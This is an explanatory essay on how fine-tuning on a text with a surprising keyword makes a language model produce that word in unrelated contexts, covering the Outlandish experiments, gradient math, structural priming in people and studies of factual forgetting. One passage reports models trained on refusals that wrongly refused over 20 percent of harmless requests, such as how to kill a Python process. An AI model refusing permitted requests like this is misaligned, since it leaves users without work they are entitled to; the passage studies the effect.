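Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many words, but a keyword's surprise can be highest when entropy is low, because nearly all the probability is on another word. If ten colors each have a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 2.3, and so is the surprise of whichever color appears. If yellow has a probability of 0.99 and ten other colors, including vermilion, have 0.001 each, the entropy is only about 0.08, but vermilion's surprise is 6.9.

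The keyword's probability before training had the highest average correlation with priming and was the most consistent predictor of it. Less probable keywords primed more. Sun and colleagues show the coefficients only in a chart, without exact values. In a blog post, *What happens when LLMs learn new things*, one of the researchers describes many of the other correlations as small or moderate.

The main analysis used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The researchers repeated the analysis with Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the texts, and got very similar results. This check is useful because keyword probabilities range over several powers of ten, so taking their logarithm can change Pearson's coefficient a lot but doesn't affect Spearman's.

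Overall loss predicted priming less well than the probability of a single word did. If a text primed because it was strange in general, overall loss should have predicted priming at least as well. This suggests that how strongly a word primes depends mainly on how surprising that word is.

The pattern is unlikely to be a lucky result of picking the best of eight candidate predictors, because it recurred under many different training conditions. It appeared in PaLM-2 in two sizes and with both Alpaca and Wikipedia as the ordinary training material. It also appeared in the instruction-tuned FLAN, and in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b when they were trained alongside Wikipedia. The pattern therefore isn't specific to one model, but every condition used the same 1,320 texts, so it may still depend on something peculiar to the way Gemini wrote them.

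Sun and colleagues also noticed that texts primed if their keyword had a probability below about 0.001, but primed very little if it was above that threshold.

### Comparing texts with the same keyword

The strongest evidence comes from comparing texts that share a keyword. Because these texts also share test prompts and starting probabilities, any difference in their priming must come from the words around the keyword. Sun and colleagues plotted the twelve keywords separately and report that the relationship between surprise and priming held across them.

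Comparisons between keywords lack this control. Purple is a common word and vermilion a rare one, so vermilion will tend to be less probable both in its own texts and after the test prompts. Suppose training raised either word to a probability of 0.01 after the test prompts, whichever text the model had learned. If purple started at 0.002 and vermilion at 0.00001, every purple text would score 5 and every vermilion text 1,000. Someone who pooled the two groups would find that texts with improbable keywords prime far more, even though the choice of text made no difference within either group.

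Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) encountered the same problem with grammar in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*. They further trained each of 75 small LSTMs, an older type of neural language model, on 20 sentences that shared a structure, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed". They then measured how far the surprise of other sentences fell, and found that the fall was proportional to their initial surprise. A structure could therefore appear to respond strongly to priming simply because it had started out improbable.

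Prasad and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a straight line to the relationship and subtracting it:

adjusted change = measured change − slope × surprise of the test sentence before training

Here they measured the surprise relative to its average over all the test sentences. A similar correction for Outlandish would use the keyword's surprise after the test prompts. This would make comparisons between keywords fairer, although twelve keywords are few points for fitting a line.

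Even texts with the same keyword vary in truth as well as surprise. They range from true statements to nonsense, and the keyword is usually more surprising in a false statement than in a true one. Perhaps models spread false information more readily than true information, and the keyword's probability predicts priming only because it is a good indicator of falsehood.

Some of the texts separate surprise from falsehood. One of the boring stories mentions an artist who "was from Tajikistan". Nothing about this is false or even odd, but a model has many countries to choose from, and Tajikistan is unlikely to be high on the list. The story should therefore cause priming if surprise is what matters, but not if falsehood is. A good test would be whether keyword probability still predicts priming among the 120 boring stories alone, ten for each keyword. Sun and colleagues compare the average priming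 of the eleven categories and find significant differences between some of them, but they do not report the correlation within each category.

A correlation cannot settle what causes priming. The researchers therefore also rewrote some texts to make the keyword less surprising, and priming fell.

### Is there a real break at 0.001?

Sun and colleagues found the threshold by inspecting their plots. They do not report a test of whether the relationship breaks at 0.001 or bends smoothly around it, and the two can look much the same on a logarithmic scale. Take an invented formula with no break in it:

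priming score = 1 + 0.001 / keyword probability

| Keyword probability | Priming score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 11 |
| 0.00001 | 101 |

The score barely changes as the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01. It rises more than fivefold between 0.001 and 0.0001, and each further tenfold drop in probability multiplies it by more than nine. On logarithmic axes, the curve would be flat at higher probabilities, bend near 0.001 and be steep below that.

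If priming changed abruptly somewhere between keyword probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.002, a developer could train on a text at 0.002 and worry only about one at 0.0005. If it changed smoothly, the two texts would differ only in how much priming they caused, and the cut-off would depend on how much the developer was willing to accept.

A bend can also shift. If the constant in the formula were 0.01 instead of 0.001, perhaps because the model saw the text more often or took larger steps, the bend would move to 0.01. It is striking that different models agreed on a value near 0.001, but the main experiments all used the same learning rate, the same batch size and either 20 or 40 exposures. Surprising keywords also primed more in the runs with fewer, more widely spaced exposures, but Sun and colleagues don't say whether the threshold stayed in the same place.

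A model's vocabulary also affects the measured probability, since some models split rare words into fragments. If the first fragment of "Tajikistan" is "Taj", its probability also includes continuations such as "Taj Mahal". A probability of 0.001 therefore means something slightly different in each model, which is another reason to treat the threshold as approximate.

### Applying the rule to ordinary text

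Measuring keyword probability takes little compute, because a developer only has to run the model once over the new text, without any training. The developer has to use the model they plan to train, since the probability may differ between models.

Ordinary text is harder to assess because it has no designated keyword with test prompts ready for it. A news article may contain dozens of words with a probability below 0.001, including names, figures and words in unusual phrases. The Outlandish study offers no way to tell which of these the model will produce in unrelated contexts after training. For example, most of the vermilion texts also contain "hurricane" and "lullaby", but Sun and colleagues report no priming scores for those words.

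A low probability may also have little to do with what a text claims. For example, a model that learns the surprising last word of the awkward ending about "the economic realities of the teacher" has learned nothing new about teachers. By the rule, training on such a text could still cause priming, so a developer who filtered training data by surprise would flag clumsy writing along with new facts.

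### The puzzle of shuffled text

An earlier study by part of the same team, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), suggested a more complicated relationship. It was mainly about how long a model remembers a false fact. Its dataset, also named Outlandish, was much smaller and built around five facts that conflict with common knowledge. Each was two sentences long and had four or five unusual keywords. One was that mammals come from Uranus and arrived on Earth 79 million years ago, riding the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs.

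The researchers produced at least 200 rewordings of each fact. For comparison, they also made a mundane version, which used the same keywords in sensible sentences, and a shuffled version, which kept the opening words and scrambled the rest. They added these texts to the fine-tuning data for PaLM-8B, a Google model with eight billion parameters.

After learning about the mammals from Uranus, the model used the digits 7 and 9 to complete sentences about how fast mammals run, how far they travel and what their DNA contains. The mundane and shuffled versions caused significantly less priming. The model also still recalled keywords from the conflicting facts 10,000 training steps after their last appearance, even when a fact had appeared only ten times, but it forgot the mundane and shuffled versions much faster. In 2024, Sun and colleagues concluded that there was a "sweet spot" of novelty between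 the familiar and the random, and compared it to the way people forget experiences that are boring or incomprehensible.

The weak priming from mundane text roughly fits the later rule, since words in sensible sentences are usually less surprising. But the example of "79" fits less clearly. In the mundane version, mammals arose earlier than 79 million years ago. Many other numbers would have worked equally well in that sentence, so the model probably gave "79" a low probability there too.

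Shuffled text is the main difficulty in using surprise to predict priming. Part of the shuffled version reads "Mammals years ago came 79 toilet killed epistemic dinosaurs". It is hard to imagine a model expecting "79" at that point. If priming depended on surprise alone, the shuffled version should have primed about as much as the original, but it did not.

The difference could be noise, since the 2024 study illustrates priming with a single number and three test prompts, a small basis for a general claim about shuffled text. The timing of the tests may also have contributed. The later study measured priming as soon as the exposures ended, while the 2024 experiments followed models through thousands of further steps. If the 2024 priming test came late in that period, the effect of the shuffled text would have had more time to fade.

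Another possible explanation is that the keyword's share of the loss depends on the words around it. In the original fact, many of the words are fairly easy to predict, so the unusual ones account for much of the loss. In shuffled text, almost every word is surprising, so the keyword contributes a smaller share, and training may change the model less in response to it. This would also fit the finding that keyword probability predicts priming better than overall loss does.

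The keyword's position is perhaps the most natural explanation. In the original fact, "79" appears where a number belongs, as it would in a sentence about running speed. In the shuffled version, it appears between "came" and "toilet". A model could learn to produce "79" there without becoming more likely to produce it in a normal sentence. Surprise would then determine how much the model has to learn, and the similarity between the training text and the test prompt would determine how much of that learning carries over. If this is right, keyword probability predicts priming well in Outlandish partly because most of its texts are grammatical and put the keyword in a natural place.

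The larger dataset allows a better test because it includes 120 shuffled texts, which could be compared with unshuffled texts that have the same keyword and about the same keyword probability. If the shuffled texts primed less, surprise alone would not be enough to explain priming. The overall correlation held with the shuffled texts included, but they are only one in eleven of the texts, so they could depart from the rule without weakening the correlation much.

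### Rare sentence structures and human speakers

Sun and colleagues liken their finding to the role of surprise in forming new memories in the hippocampus, a part of the brain. A more detailed parallel comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. People tend to reuse sentence structures they have just encountered, which psychologists call structural priming. For example, someone who has heard "I gave a book to her" becomes more likely to say "he sent a letter to the judge" than "he sent the judge a letter". Psychologists have found that less expected structures prime more strongly, which is known as the inverse frequency effect.

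The effect depends on the verb as well as on how rare a structure is overall. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) explains that each verb has its own preference between the two structures. A sentence primes more strongly when it puts a verb in the structure it appears in less often. This closely resembles the comparison of Outlandish texts that share a keyword, since people hear the same structure each time and only its probability in context changes.

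In a 2013 paper, Jaeger and Snider linked the effect to prediction error. The idea builds on a 2006 paper by Chang, Dell and Bock, which described a neural network that learns sentence structure from its own mistakes. On this account, people constantly predict what comes next and adjust their expectations when they are wrong. A larger error leads to a larger adjustment, so an unexpected structure primes more strongly. A gradient step on a language model works in a broadly similar way.

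The rival explanation is that a structure briefly stays active in memory after someone hears it, without any learning. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2018), in *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading*, cite evidence from 2000 that leftover activation cannot account for all structural priming. It is still unclear whether every inverse frequency effect in people requires learning.

Van Schijndel and Linzen imitated this kind of adaptation with a small neural language model, an LSTM trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. They updated its weights once after every sentence it processed. On a set of stories, this lowered its perplexity from 141 to 87. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The adapted model's surprise also predicted human reading times better than the original model's.

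In another experiment, van Schijndel and Linzen mixed 100 sentences such as "The boy threw the dog the ball" into 1,000 unrelated ones. After adapting to all 1,100, the model was much better at predicting new sentences with the same structure, even though they shared no content words with the old ones. With the best learning rate, perplexity on the new sentences fell by 84 percent. This is spillover from training, as in the vermilion experiment, but here it is useful. Van Schijndel and Linzen also expected more surprising words to cause more adaptation in their model, but they did not test this. The Outlandish result agrees with that expectation, in larger models and for single content words.

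Later work found the inverse frequency effect in models that only read the priming sentence in their prompt, with no change to their weights. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports that both the surprise of the priming sentence and the preferences of its verb predict how strongly it primes. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, also found the effect and argue from it that models learn from errors even while reading a prompt.

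This seems to conflict with the Outlandish experiments, in which the link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt. But the two sets of experiments measured different things. A grammatical structure can be reused in almost any sentence, while a word like "vermilion" fits only a few. The Outlandish prompt also introduced the text as a strange story, which may have made its oddest word less surprising.

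How a model produces the effect within a prompt is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted internal representations from prompts that contained priming sentences and added them to the model's representations as it processed new prompts. This was enough to cause structural priming. The representations also carried information about how unexpected the priming sentence was, but adding them did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect, so they seem to capture only part of what happens when the model reads the priming sentence in the prompt.

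Surprise does not strengthen every kind of priming in people. In *No Effects of Predictability on Word-Meaning Priming and Incidental Memory*, Keller, Mak and colleagues (2026) studied homonyms, which are words with several unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They found that predictability had no effect on the priming that occurs after people encounter a homonym in a sentence that favors one of its meanings. Like the vermilion experiment, and unlike structural priming, this kind of priming concerns individual words.

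## How surprise could turn into spread

With a softmax, once a keyword is improbable, making it even more improbable hardly changes the size of a training step. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the idea that a surprising keyword primes more because its larger error causes a larger step. A more improbable keyword does, however, require the model to move further before it has learned the text.

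### The size of one step

The training loss at the keyword's position is the keyword's surprise, −log p. Calculus gives the rate at which this loss changes with each logit:

rate for the keyword's logit = p − 1

rate for the logit of another word with probability q = q

If training could adjust the logits directly, one gradient step with learning rate η would raise the keyword's logit by η(1 − p), where p is the keyword's probability, and lower every other word's logit by η times that word's probability.

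| Keyword's probability | Surprise | Push on its logit (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.99999 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, surprise grows by two thirds, but the push grows by only a tenth of a percent. So a single step can't explain why the more surprising of two improbable keywords primes more.

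A more surprising keyword could spread more because training has to raise its logit further. If all other logits stay fixed, raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to 0.5 takes a logit increase of 11.5, while starting from 0.001 takes only 6.9. Each training step pushes the logit up by nearly the same amount until the keyword becomes probable, so the more surprising keyword needs more steps, and each one can spill into other contexts.

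The Outlandish experiments used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have recently been. Doubling a gradient at every step would therefore leave the step sizes about the same. Adam may also keep the steps from shrinking as quickly as 1 − p does when the model learns the keyword. The exact proportions in the table therefore do not carry over to these experiments, but Adam gives no new reason to expect larger steps for more surprising words.

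### How much of a push reaches another context

While trying to explain factual forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues derived a formula for how surprise could turn into spread. They taught models thousands of facts in their experiments, but the formula starts from one training step on one fact.

They treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a single matrix *W* that links subjects to answers. Each subject has an internal representation, its key *k*, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u_y*. The logit of *y* for that subject is the inner product of *u_y* and *Wk*. A gradient step on a new fact with key *k* and answer *a* changes the matrix by

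change in W = η (u_a − ū) kᵀ

where *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them before the step. For another subject, with key *k′*, the logit of *y* then changes by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k · k′]

The first bracket, the answer side, depends on the new answer and on what the model expected instead, and it is the same for every other subject. The second bracket, the key overlap, determines how much of the change each subject receives. In Kaplan and colleagues' example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece shifts the model's answer for Milan toward Greece because the two names have similar keys.

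The formula extends naturally to the vermilion text if *k* stands for the model's representation just before the keyword and *k′* for its representation at the end of a test prompt. Suppose the answer vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The answer side for the keyword is then 1 − p, as in the table. Take the earlier example in which the model gave yellow 0.73, red 0.27 and vermilion 0.002 as the color of joy. One step on that text would change the logits after the prompt about sand by these amounts, each multiplied by η and the key overlap:

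- vermilion: +0.998
- yellow: −0.73
- red: −0.27
- gray: 0

Gray does not change, because it was not a color the model predicted for joy. Real word vectors are not perpendicular, so a word with a vector similar to vermilion's, perhaps "scarlet", could rise too.

The derivation assumes small steps and fixed keys, but real training also changes the keys. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with 10,000 facts, the middle-layer representations of known places drifted by a cosine distance of about 0.11. Kaplan and colleagues also extend the formula to facts stored across many parts of a network. The change is then a weighted sum of similar products, each with its own key overlap, so the general conclusion still holds.

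Kaplan and colleagues split the total change from learning many facts into a systematic pull toward the new answers and a fluctuation that comes from chance similarities between answer vectors. As the number of facts grows, the pull stays bounded but the fluctuation can keep growing, and they use this growth to explain why forgetting gets worse. Priming involves a single fact and its own keyword, so it depends mainly on the systematic pull, which equals η(1 − p) times the key overlap.

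When they taught a model a million facts about city-like names, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 38 percentage points whether the answers were real or invented countries, and by 41 points when the answers were random labels. The kind of answer therefore made little difference to forgetting. But they did not measure how much more probable the new answers became in other contexts, so priming could still depend on how surprising an answer is.

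### The general decomposition

Ren and Sutherland use a more general formula that does not assume a memory matrix. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it from the same product of gradients that determines whether learning one word makes another more probable. The derivation separates the effect of the weights on the logits from the effect of the logits on the probabilities:

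change in log-probabilities in the other context ≈ −η × A × K × G

- *G* is the error in the learned context, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the target. Its entries are p − 1 for the keyword and q for every other word.
- *K* describes how strongly the two contexts are connected. It has an entry for each pair of words, which gives the effect of a push on one word's logit in the learned context on the other word's logit in the other context.
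- *A* converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities in the other context.

Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the logits is a special case. In their memory matrix, the entry of *K* for two words is the inner product of the words' vectors times the key overlap. Multiplying this *K* by −ηG gives their formula.

The remaining factor, *A*, has little effect on priming at first. If the keyword's logit after the test prompt rises by a small amount *d* and the other logits stay fixed, its log-probability rises by *d*(1 − *p′*), where *p′* is the keyword's probability there. While *p′* is small, this rise is nearly *d*.

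Ren tested the decomposition on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on a 4 also made the network more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, but had almost no effect on its predictions for a 0. The network evidently treated a 4 and a 9 as similar. For a language model, the decomposition becomes a sum over all the words in the training text. Training on the vermilion text therefore raises the probability of "hurricane" and "lullaby" at their own positions, as well as "vermilion" at the end.

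A one-step formula can be applied to a whole training run only if *K* stays reasonably stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that *K* hardly changes in very wide networks trained with small learning rates. Ordinary language models may not behave this way. Ren relies on the weaker assumption that the ranking of which inputs affect one another most stays about the same, which held through most of training in the digit experiment.

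Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found similar stability in language models. They fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models also refused more than 20 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The size of *K* between the harmful and harmless requests started high and stayed fairly stable during fine-tuning.

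Lu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a weighted similarity between two prompts' hidden representations sets an approximate upper limit on *K*. This gives some support for using key overlap as a stand-in for *K*, but the limit only guarantees that spillover is small when the representations are dissimilar. Prompts with similar representations could still have little effect on each other.

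### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not published results. Suppose training continues until the keyword has a probability of 0.5 in the injected text, and only the keyword's logit changes. Suppose also that half of each increase in the logit carries over to a test prompt (an overlap of 0.5), and that the keyword is still improbable there when training ends.

A keyword that starts at 0.00001 needs a logit rise of 11.5, so its logit rises by about 5.76 at the test prompt. For an improbable word, adding 5.76 to the logit multiplies the probability by the exponential of 5.76, about 316. The same calculation for other starting points and overlaps gives:

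| Keyword's starting probability | Logit rise in the text | Times likelier elsewhere, overlap 0.25 | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 18 | 316 | 5,600 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 32 | 178 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 |

In general, if the keyword starts at probability *p* in the text,

times likelier elsewhere ≈ [(1 − p) / p]^overlap

Every step in this example follows the same rule and every text has the same overlap, so surprise alone produces the large difference. But overlap matters just as much. A keyword that starts at 0.001 with an overlap of 0.75 primes far more than one that starts at 0.00001 with an overlap of 0.25.

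The value 0.5 is a guess. Kaplan and colleagues measured average cosine similarities of 0.45 to 0.71 between the last-layer representations of real cities and several kinds of invented place names. Those figures are for names rather than whole sentences, and the cosine between two representations need not equal the fraction of a logit's rise that carries over. Sun and colleagues did not measure overlap for the Outlandish texts.

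The example also shows that a firm answer is hard to change. In the earlier case, gray starts at 0.8 as the color of sand and vermilion at 0.00001, so making vermilion 316 times more likely raises it only to about 0.003. If training stops when vermilion reaches 0.5 in the text, an overlap of about 0.98 is needed to close the gap of 11.3 between the logits of gray and vermilion. If training continues until vermilion reaches 0.99, its logit rises by 16.1 in the text, and an overlap of 0.7 is enough. Under this account, the reported change from gray to vermilion would require a very well-learned text, a large overlap, or both.

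### Too much priming from unsurprising words

With an overlap of 0.5, each tenfold drop in keyword probability multiplies the priming by about 3.2. On logarithmic axes, the relationship is almost a straight line for improbable keywords, with no threshold at 0.001 or anywhere else.

Sun and colleagues report very little priming for keywords that start above 0.001. In the example, however, a keyword that starts at 0.01 becomes about ten times more likely elsewhere. If training continues until the keyword reaches 0.99 instead of 0.5, all the figures in the overlap-0.5 column grow about tenfold, and even a keyword that starts at 0.1 becomes 30 times more likely. The simple account therefore seems to predict too much priming from unsurprising words.

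A smaller overlap would reduce these figures, but it would flatten the line. With an overlap of 0.2, a keyword that starts at a probability of 0.01 becomes about 2.5 times as likely, which is perhaps close enough to "very little", but one that starts at 0.00001 becomes only ten times as likely. No single overlap gives both almost no priming above 0.001 and steeply rising priming below it.

The overlap might instead depend on how surprising the keyword is. If a text describes the pigment made from cinnabar, and the model already expects "vermilion" at the end, its representation at that point may be specific to that pigment and have little in common with its representation after the prompt about sand. At the end of the text about joy, the model may represent little more than that a color comes next, and a color also comes next after the prompt about sand. Surprising keywords would then tend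 to have larger overlaps and prime more from the first step.

This is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it without training on the whole dataset. For texts with the same keyword, they could compare the representation before the keyword with those at the ends of the test prompts. If these were more similar when the keyword was less probable, surprise would partly reflect overlap, and distance would explain less of the correlation.

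### Are memorization and priming linked?

Sun and colleagues considered a version of the distance explanation. Learning a surprising text requires a larger change in the keyword's probability, for example from 0.00001 to 1 instead of from 0.1 to 1. If changes in memorization cause changes in priming, surprising texts should also prime more.

To test this, they followed the logarithms of the memorization score and the priming score through the first five gradient steps, using the texts for four of the keywords. With a constant overlap, the two should rise together:

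change in log priming score ≈ overlap × change in log memorization score

In PaLM-2, texts with larger gains in memorization had larger gains in priming, but not in Llama or Gemma. The instruction-tuned FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM-2, so instruction tuning can apparently change the relationship.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models learn to prime in different ways and write that "the mechanism still eludes us". These differences are a serious problem for the simplest account, because keyword probability predicted priming in all of these models, and an explanation that works only for PaLM-2 would not explain that pattern in the others.

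However, the test does not rule out a role for distance. At the start of training, improbable keywords all receive nearly the same push. Their memorization scores may then differ mostly for other reasons, and their priming scores may differ because the texts overlap differently with the test prompts. The two gains could therefore be unrelated during the first five steps, and distance would matter only once the less surprising keywords had become probable and stopped receiving large pushes.

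Adam also makes the first few steps hard to interpret. If its running estimates start from zero, the first step moves almost every parameter by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The formulas for plain gradient steps describe such an update poorly. Ren's derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, and he leaves mechanisms such as Adam's as a possible extension.

Repeating the test at the end of training would not settle the question. By then, the memorization scores of well-learned texts mostly reflect their keyword probabilities, so a correlation between those scores and priming would add little new information.

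Other fine-tuning experiments suggest that spillover does not always rise steadily with learning. Ren tracked the probability of several kinds of responses while models with up to 2.8 billion parameters learned from 5,000 examples. Rewordings of a correct answer first became more probable and later less so. Ren attributes the early rise to the rewordings' similarity to the exact answer. As the model becomes confident in the exact answer, this effect weakens, and the rewordings lose probability because they compete with that answer. Correct answers to other training questions kept becoming more probable, even when paired with the wrong question, because the model was also learning those answers directly.

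These results come from many examples learned together and concern whole responses. They still make it risky to assume, as in the worked example, that a fixed fraction of every gain in memorization becomes priming.

### Is three exposures enough?

In the spaced runs, the link between keyword probability and priming was clear after only three exposures. The distance account can explain this only if each exposure has a large effect.

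Another invented example shows why. Suppose each exposure raises the keyword's logit in the text by a fixed strength times 1 − p, half of the rise carries over to a test prompt, and the ordinary training between exposures changes nothing. After three exposures, the keyword becomes this many times likelier after the test prompt:

| Keyword's starting probability | Strength 1 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
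| 0.1 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 88 |
| 0.00001 | 4.5 | 380 |

At strength 1, keywords with starting probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 prime equally, because neither is close to being learned. The more surprising keyword has reached a probability of only about 0.0002 in the text. At strength 4, that keyword has reached about 0.59, and the less surprising ones have already stopped receiving large pushes. The full pattern is visible after three exposures at this strength.

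Real training would probably need even stronger exposures to produce the same result, since the ordinary batches in between may undo some of the learning. If the keywords were still improbable in their own texts after three exposures, distance could not explain a difference in priming between a keyword that started at a probability of 0.001 and one that started at 0.00001. A difference in overlap could explain it, because overlap would affect priming from the first exposure.

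Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the keyword's logit after every exposure, both in the injected text and following each test prompt. The logit's rise following a prompt, divided by its rise in the text, is the fraction that carried over. If distance explains the pattern, this fraction should be similar for surprising and unsurprising keywords, and their priming should differ only once the less surprising ones are nearly learned. If surprising keywords have larger overlaps, their fraction should be higher from the start.

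## Which other predictions move

The worked example assumed that half of each rise in a keyword's logit carries over to a test prompt. In a real model this fraction varies by context, which determines where spillover occurs. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that teach a model hundreds, thousands or a million new facts together and then count the old answers it has lost. These experiments measure factual forgetting rather than priming, so they provide only indirect evidence about the vermilion text.

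### Two findings from 2024

An early result was that forgetting can reach well beyond the subject of the new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on questions about 12 relations, such as the location of a place. They varied how many of the answers the model already knew. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm while it had learned only a few of them. As it learned the rest, its accuracy on separate test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

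accuracy in percent ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set that consists of known facts the model now answers correctly, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. When half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, learning all the known answers adds 3.65 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.15.

Accuracy also fell on seven relations that never appeared in training, although the drop was smaller (3.0 × U). Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at answering who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. This habit could affect any question, even one unlike the new facts.

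Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested a more selective explanation, using knowledge edits instead of fine-tuning on many facts. One edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, after which the model should also give Arabic as his language. For each pair of an edited fact and a related one, they calculated

gradient similarity = cosine of the angle between the two facts' gradients

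Related answers followed the edit better when the gradients were more similar. The correlation varied with the model, the editing method and the measure of success, and reached 0.85 at best. The one-step formula for how learning one word changes the probability of another uses the same gradients but also accounts for their lengths.

One common error looked a lot like priming. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model tended to answer "Syria". The edited fact's gradient was more similar to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic".

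However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that an edit should leave unchanged, which are the closest counterpart to the color of sand. The editing methods are designed to confine their changes, so perhaps those answers changed too little for a correlation to appear. Gradient similarity is better established as a predictor of an edit's desired consequences than of unwanted spillover.

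### City-like names and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why language models forget facts: a habit of giving unsupported answers; limited storage, in which new facts push out old ones; and interference, in which learning a fact disturbs others with similar internal representations.

Every question had the form "Which country is X located in?", and only the name X varied. Some names were made to look like cities by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining the pieces, so that Bergamo and Pasadena became Bergadena. The others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Each name was randomly assigned a real country, and every country was used about equally often. The model learned all the new facts in every condition, so differences in learning could not explain differences in forgetting.

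With city-like names, forgetting grew from several percentage points at 1,000 facts, the smallest scale, to 39 points at a million. With identifiers, it stayed between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Either a general habit of guessing or a shortage of storage should have caused similar forgetting in both cases.

One could object that the identifiers look so odd that the model treats them as a separate kind of question, and so might learn to guess about them while still answering normally about cities. Another test by Kaplan and colleagues bears on this objection. They created intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens of the kind found in identifiers, and taught the model 10,000 facts of each type.

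| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity is the average cosine between last-layer representations. The researchers measured it before any fine-tuning, so it could have predicted the order of the four results.

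Forgetting rose gradually with similarity, which counts against a sharp division between cities and everything else. It does not quite rule out a habit, because a habit could also apply more strongly to names that look more like cities. Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real cities from other things by their representations. It gave the four types of name average probabilities of being a city of 0.29, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.71, and forgetting rose in the same order. A habit that spreads in proportion to similarity would be very hard to distinguish from interference, and the distinction may not matter for predicting where errors will appear.

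The representations of known places drifted by about 0.11 with city-like names and by about 0.05 with identifiers. In both cases, the drift reached about 0.05 in the first pass through the data, presumably because the model was learning the question format.

Every question in this experiment was about location, so the results do not explain the damage Gekhman and colleagues found in other relations. "Where is Benedict located?" and "Who founded Science of Mind?" share little beyond being short factual questions. Either that similarity is enough to cause the damage, or the model also learns some more general habit.

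### The forgetting law

From the associative-memory formula, Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule for how likely a known fact is to be lost:

chance of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η × √(S / d)) )

Here *m* is the known fact's margin, the gap before fine-tuning between the logit of its correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. η is the learning rate, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. *S* is the sum of the squared key overlaps between the known fact and each new fact. The function *g* decreases as its input increases, but the derivation does not determine its exact shape.

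A fact is lost when the accumulated disturbance from the new facts exceeds its margin. This disturbance is the fluctuation caused by chance similarities between answer vectors. Its parts partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of new facts. It is also proportional to the size of the overlaps.

Suppose a known fact has a margin of 2, and 1,000 new facts produce a typical disturbance of 0.5. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the chance of one larger than 2 is about one in 30,000. With 16,000 new facts the typical disturbance is 2, and the chance rises to about one in six. Halving all the overlaps would then bring it down to about one in 44. (These numbers are invented.)

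The law also implies that a model should first lose the facts it knows less firmly, because their margins are smaller. This fits the main experiment with real facts. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had answered correctly under only some prompts, and by about 13 points on facts it had answered correctly under every prompt.

The comparison between a million identifiers and 10,000 city-like names fits the law less well. If all keys have length 1, *S* is at most 10,000 for the 10,000 names, because no cosine can exceed 1, while an average cosine of 0.45 gives an *S* of at least 200,000 for the million identifiers. The law would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused about 4 points of forgetting and the city-like names caused 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues say the law predicts only rankings, and it gets this ranking wrong if the measured cosines are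 used as the key overlaps.

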